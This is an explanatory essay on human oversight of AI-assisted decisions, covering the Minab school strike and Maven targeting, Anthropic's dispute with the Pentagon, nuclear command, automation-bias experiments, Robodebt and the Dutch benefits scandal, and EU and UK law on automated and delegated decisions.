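On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare puts it at more than 170. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were responsible. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. In September, UN-backed experts included the strike in a report on possible American war crimes, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

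The best-supported explanation is out-of-date intelligence. The building had once been part of a military base, and American maps didn't show that it had become a school.

The role of AI is much less certain. Klare calls it unclear, but also describes a preliminary military assessment according to which the building ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. In March, officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they blamed on "human error in wartime". RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also blames faulty historical data, though it considers it almost certain that AI tools helped track the target, model it or choose the weapon. O'Connor cites later press reports of ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Officials who had just been praising Maven had a reason to play down its part, but without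 the Pentagon's findings, nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether the AI proposed the school as a target, ranked it or merely displayed it.

The system may have contributed to the strike even if a person made an error. If a map is wrong, an officer who checks a proposed target against the same map will approve it as readily after 29 minutes as after 86 seconds. More time helps only if the officer uses it to check another source, such as a recent satellite image or a list of schools.

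Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian casualties, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. In a hypothetical case, officers strike 100 targets a day and 1% are mistakes, so they make one mistake a day. If AI lets them strike 1,000 a day and halves the error rate, they make five. The military could then truthfully report that AI had made its targeting more accurate, even though it was killing more civilians by mistake.

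People made such mistakes long before AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. He says militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them. The Pentagon has also made checking harder. According to the Brennan Center, it has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing and closed most of its programmes for protecting civilians.

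### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit what a government does with AI. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading language model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it provided Maven's language features. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. When they renegotiated it in early 2026, Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to allow "any lawful use".

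Accounts differ on who was trying to change the terms. CSIS writes that the Pentagon had already accepted both restrictions and now wanted to remove them, which would mean Anthropic was defending an existing agreement. The Brennan Center describes the restrictions as promises that Anthropic requested after the Maduro operation.

When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", which requires other contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

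Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws. In August a federal judge in California found that one of them was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A senior Pentagon official then reaffirmed the ban, although the administration was not fully united on it (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

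On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued presence in its systems as a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Morse based this on the court's reversal of rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

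Even if the military had accepted all of Anthropic's terms, Claude could still have helped rank targets in Iran. A ban on fully autonomous weapons rules out level 5, but Maven works at levels 1 to 3, with an officer ordering each strike. The terms therefore limited the authority the military could give Claude much more than they limited Claude's influence over which targets officers chose.

Anthropic had bargaining power because it was hard to replace. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting a new model to classified systems takes a lot of work. He added that the department would never again depend on a single vendor, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. A supplier's restriction can delay a government that depends on that supplier, but the restriction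 won't hold for long if rivals accept the work without it.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that an elected government, not a company, should decide which lawful weapons the country uses. That argument would be stronger if the law set more limits on military AI. Congress has done very little to regulate it, according to the Brennan Center, so "any lawful use" covers a great deal. If Congress passed the limits on autonomous weapons that the Brennan Center recommends, they would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model.

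### Nuclear weapons

In the survey that put AGI at around 2032, 96% of practitioners agreed that humans, not AI, should make any decision about whether to use nuclear weapons, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). The survey also found that 89% agreed AI should not autonomously control the systems that leaders use to command and communicate with nuclear forces.

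They were more divided about using AI within those systems under human control. Half of those who answered found it concerning, while 21% viewed it positively. Only 42 specialists in nuclear and related weapons took this part of the survey, so these shares are about 21 and 9 people.

They worried most about advice from AI. Among their top three risks, 62% named mistaken or ambiguous warnings from AI, and the same share named automation bias under time pressure. A leader may have only minutes to respond to a warning of a missile attack, and in Payne's simulated crises, deadlines made some models far more likely to use nuclear weapons.

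Even a very accurate warning system can be wrong most of the times it sounds the alarm. Suppose a real attack begins on one day in a million, and the system detects every real attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. (These numbers are invented.) Over a million days, it would give:

- 1 true warning
- about 100 false warnings

The system would be right on 99.99% of days, but only about 1% of its warnings would be real. A leader who knew only the first figure might trust a false alarm. The leader would still make the formal decision, but the warning would have strongly influenced it.

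In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control and involvement for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. The 2022 commitment is broader, because it also covers the information that reaches a leader. But "involvement" could mean anything from doing the analysis to briefly reviewing a machine's summary.

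These are political statements, which a later government can abandon, and Russia joined neither. Compliance is also hard to verify. An outside observer might notice a missile that launches without an order, but could hardly tell whether a leader's briefing came from an analyst or an AI system. The practitioners agreed that nobody yet has a reliable way to check how countries use AI in nuclear command. Most favoured smaller steps, such as sharing information about this use (72%) and setting red lines for specific uses (62%).

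Human control may also not be enough, because AI and other new technologies can corrupt the information that people rely on. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that drew on interviews with 32 experts, describes a concern that keeping a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient". An enemy could, for example, use commercial data to identify the people who run a country's nuclear forces, then send each of them tailored false messages by phone or personal email. People would still make every decision, but they would base some of them on false information.

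Shaw and colleagues also list more reliable warning among the opportunities. In the example above, cutting false alarms from one day in 10,000 to one in a million would raise the share of warnings that are real from about 1% to 50%. That would be a strong reason to use AI in warning systems, even if AI had no authority to launch a weapon. But nobody could confirm such a low rate from experience, since a million days is more than 2,700 years.

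## Whether human approval keeps the decision human

When an American officer orders a strike from Maven's list, or a JPMorgan portfolio manager votes as Proxy IQ recommends, a person makes the formal decision. People who expect institutions to change slowly think this approval keeps humans in control. Those who expect a quick handover to AI think competition will eliminate it, and those who emphasize how strongly advice influences decisions suspect it is often already a formality.

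Human approval keeps a decision human if the person would have rejected a bad proposal. The approval rate doesn't show whether they would have. Suppose an official accepts 98 of 100 proposals from an AI system. If two were bad and the official rejected both, the review worked perfectly. If ten were bad and the official rejected only two of them, the official approved eight bad proposals. One way to tell these cases apart is to include some proposals with known errors and count how many the official rejects. Airports test their security staff this way, using X-ray machines that occasionally add a picture of a weapon to the image of an ordinary bag.

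### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence, can make a reviewer miss the machine's errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A central banker makes an error of commission by voting for a rate rise because a faulty model recommended it, and an error of omission by overlooking a banking problem because the model's summary left it out.

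People may approve an AI system's mistakes because they don't notice them, trust the system over their own judgment, or are too lazy to correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a favourable view of AI. An official who can approve a decision with one click but has to fill in a form to object has a similar incentive to let mistakes through.

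Better AI can make the problem worse. In a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 500 correct summaries has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it came from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overruled it and shot the plane down.

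### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022 and were all aged 25 or under with some university education.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, judging by its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten trials:

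1. The participant had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden.
2. A "team member" recommended an answer. This was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.
3. The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

In some trials participants received no advice, which gave the researchers a control group. They measured automation bias only in the five easier trials, where participants could check the advice against a picture guide.

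| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer from the AI, as a share of the easier trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of the easier trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 8.3% and 18.2% figures are higher because they cover only trials in which the AI was wrong. They are also adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. On either measure, the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did.

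The last row probably exaggerates how much more often people reject good advice than follow bad advice. It may count cadets who were right from the start and changed nothing as having rejected correct advice. The 236 cadets each completed five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 easier trials should have included it. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer.

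The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. The young members of the public barely distinguished between these advisers.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain why they did better than the public, but Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have proved this. The public took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The task was also unusually easy to check. Cadets could compare a wing with a picture of one, but a minister setting a tax rate has no correct answer to compare it with. The result is therefore more encouraging about officers who check the labels on Maven's map than about those who approve a plan of attack.

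### Professionals who review AI advice

Even experienced professionals can do badly when the AI is wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

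Good suggestions may have raised the higher figures, so that drop may overstate how much worse people did with bad suggestions than they would have done alone. Human advice can cause the same problem. The same paper cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had.

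Results were better in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a pathology experiment published in 2026, where AI help improved performance overall. Automation bias occurred about 7% of the time, causing errors that participants would probably not have made alone. Time pressure may have made these errors more severe. It didn't make them more frequent, though there may have been too few errors to detect a difference.

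An experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues comes closer to the work of a government office or a bank. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI it came from.

The reviewers departed from the AI's advice almost half the time, so they weren't simply approving whatever it recommended. But they didn't depart from it more often when it was discriminatory, so their independence did little to correct the discrimination. Changing the AI worked better than relying on the reviewers. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

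Reviewers did better at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied in 2020. Staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overruling some recommendations required a supervisor's approval.

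The hotline staff had information about the family beyond the score, including what the caller had told them. The West Point cadets had the picture guide, and they had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Having other evidence and a prior opinion probably both help, because a reviewer with neither has nothing to compare the proposal with.

Explanations from the AI are a less reliable safeguard. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the best designs prompt people to verify the output themselves.

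By this standard, the committee that sets British interest rates is in a good position to review AI advice, because it has its own economists, several members who can disagree, and weeks to think. A minister with only one AI-written brief and little time to read it is in a poor position to do so. The committee would lose much of its advantage if the central bank replaced the economists with AI, as it might to save money.

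### When a reviewer makes things worse

A reviewer who catches mistakes can still do more harm than good. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong proposals, but also overturns a share *f* of the right ones. If every overturned right proposal leads to a bad decision, the final share of bad decisions is:

- *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The review therefore helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and the reviewer catches half of its mistakes but overturns 5% of its good proposals. The review then raises the share of bad decisions from 5% to 7.25%. To be useful, this reviewer would have to overturn fewer than about 2.6% of the good proposals. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, the limit would be about 0.5%.

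As AI improves, reviewers have fewer mistakes to fix and more chances to make a good proposal worse. For routine work with clear answers, an organisation could measure all three numbers and might reasonably stop reviewing each case. It can't do this for most major decisions, because nobody can say afterwards which proposals were wrong. It may also want a person to approve these decisions because somebody has to answer for the result, however accurate the AI is.

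### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two scandals show how review and appeal can fail. Both involved systems much simpler than today's AI, so they reveal little about how officials respond to a persuasive language model.

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, ran from 2015 to 2019. A computer took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The year's A$26,000 would average A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student would appear to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits.

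Officials used to investigate such mismatches before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, people largely had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2021 Australia's Federal Court found that about A$1.76 billion in debts had been wrongly claimed from roughly 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. This was close to level 4, except that the supposed debtor was the human who had to object.

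Appeals helped some of these people but didn't stop the scheme. By 2017 a tribunal had ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't challenge such rulings in a higher court, where a defeat would have set a precedent. It kept using the method until November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and often made them repay the full benefit over a small mistake. An early estimate was about 26,000 parents, but the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

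From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model that scored applications for risk and counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. But Amnesty International found in 2021 that these officials received no information about why the model had flagged a family. They could therefore do little except look for something wrong.

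The model can't explain the whole scandal, since many parents came under suspicion through ordinary investigations. Parents could also appeal to the courts, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court upheld the same strict repayment rule that officials applied, so an appeal was little use.

People made the major decisions in both countries. They chose to average incomes and to demand full repayment, and no machine recommended either policy. Having a person review each case might have softened the results, but the more important failure was that no one in charge changed the rules soon enough, despite thousands of complaints.

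### When the law treats advice as a decision

European law has a test for whether a machine has made a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

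The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule easily by having an employee click "approve". The CJEU considered something similar in the Schufa case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from Schufa. When she asked Schufa for her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also said that its clients, not Schufa, made the decisions.

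If the EU's highest court had accepted that argument, the woman might have had nobody to ask for an explanation. Schufa wouldn't have owed her one, because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't have given her one, because it didn't know how Schufa had calculated the score. The court instead treated the score as a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The ruling was the court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

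The ruling means that a system can count as the decider even if it formally works at level 2 or 3, but it sets no exact limit on reliance. One bank might refuse 98% of applicants with low scores without looking any further, while another checks their payslips and refuses 70%. The same score would probably count as a decision only at the first bank. A third bank might check every payslip and still refuse 98%, because people with low scores often have low incomes. An outsider who saw only the refusals couldn't tell the third bank from the first.

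The rule may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. According to the Austrian labour organisation AK Europa (2026), these would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that an early draft from the member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed their position in October 2026, but according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own. Article 22 stays as it is until a new law passes.

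### Rules about human oversight

The EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act specifically requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems will have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

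The EU's requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI does not apply yet. Out-Law's *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists it among the duties that lawmakers agreed to postpone. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment delaying them took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that they now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses. These uses include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

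Telling overseers about automation bias may do little to prevent it. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine therefore want the Act to require tests of whether human oversight works. A company could test its reviewers by planting errors, as airports do, and counting how many they catch.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest rules cover the "high-impact" AI in agencies' inventories, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with serious effects, as quoted in Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. Since the test concerns the AI's role in the decision, adding a human signature shouldn't be enough to exempt the AI from those rules.

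Agencies must test such systems before using them, monitor them, train the people who use them and ensure human oversight, according to Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says*. They must also offer people a remedy or appeal and stop using systems that don't comply, the National Law Review adds. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they complied. They can grant waivers but must disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

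Agencies judge for themselves whether an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision, and small changes in wording can matter, as they did for the 32 uses that lost their label in 2025. Policy briefs are especially likely to fall outside the definition. If an AI system drafts five of the ten papers an official reads before choosing a policy, the official can truthfully say that no single output was a principal basis for the choice.

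### Duties that ministers and directors can't pass on

The European rules mostly protect individuals from decisions about them. A homeowner could not use Article 22 to challenge a rise in interest rates, and the AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. For most major decisions, older rules about who is allowed to decide matter more.

When a British law gives a minister a power, the minister or an official acting on the minister's behalf normally has to exercise it. The courts allow officials to do this because officials answer to the minister, who answers to Parliament. Parliament can question or remove a minister who makes a terrible decision, but it can't hold a computer program responsible in any comparable way.

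The minister also has to think about the decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was not to release such land if the agriculture minister objected. The High Court overturned the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that the law gave to the housing minister. A minister with a policy of accepting whatever an AI system recommended could lose in court for the same reason.

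Parliament can remove this obstacle by passing a law, as it did for benefit decisions in 1998. It might want to, because requiring a human mind behind each decision can hurt the people the requirement is supposed to protect. In 2014 the Australian tax office sent a man called Pintarich a computer-generated letter, which appeared to say that a lump sum would settle his tax debt, including interest. He paid it, but the office later demanded more interest. In 2018 a majority of the Federal Court sided with the tax office, holding that the letter wasn't a binding decision because no official had gone through the mental process of making one.

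Company directors are in a similar position to ministers. British directors must exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, and taking advice doesn't relieve them of either duty. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person, so a voting seat like SKAI's would not be possible there. Delaware also lets directors rely in good faith on reports from employees and carefully chosen experts. Its legislature didn't write that protection with AI in mind, so a careful director would want a qualified person to vouch for an AI system's advice.

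Signing what others have prepared can breach these duties. In 2011 Australia's Federal Court ruled against the directors of Centro, a property group, who had approved accounts that listed more than A$1 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Staff had prepared the accounts and auditors had checked them, but the judge held that the directors should have read them carefully enough to notice the mistake themselves. Still, the non-executive directors received no penalty beyond the finding, so this kind of liability may not worry a busy board much.

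### Whether the law will hold back a handover

People who expect a slow handover have a strong legal argument. Moving a major decision to level 4 or 5 usually requires a new law or a change to a company's constitution. This takes time and happens in public, so opponents can fight it. The people who hold the power also risk losing in court if they give it away without permission. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. Rama still announced the AI Diella as a minister, but responsibility stayed with him.

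But an institution can obey all these laws while AI settles more and more of its decisions. This could happen at Australia's industry department, whose statement on AI is reproduced in the August 2026 version of APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*. The statement says that staff remain responsible for decisions and treat AI outputs as drafts or starting points, "not for decision-making". It also lists policy analysis, briefings, advice to government and draft recommendations among the department's uses of AI. This is neither contradictory nor improper. Yet the department could leave the statement unchanged even if staff accepted nearly every draft.

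In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect AI to contribute more directly to decisions about going to war. When AI only supports the decision, humans still make the final choice. But they worry that leaders may mistake an AI system's fluent output for real deliberation and become more willing to give up responsibility. A leader who did so would still sign the order and would break no rule about who may sign it.

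Courts can sometimes look beyond who signed a decision to what determined it, as they did in the Schufa and Lavender cases, but they need evidence. Lenders make so many decisions that a pattern of refusals can show how much they rely on a score. In the Lavender case, the minister had stated his policy in writing. A central bank committee makes far fewer decisions, and if it followed its AI system every time, that might only mean that the advice was good. AI can also write thorough reasons for a decision that someone has barely thought about, which would make the approval look careful. Courts are therefore more likely to detect hidden influence in small decisions that an institution makes in large numbers than in major ones.

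Committee members could make this influence easier to see by writing down their preferred rate before opening the AI's recommendation, much as the West Point cadets committed to a first answer. A change of mind wouldn't prove that they were wrong, and the notes wouldn't show any influence from AI-written papers they had already read.
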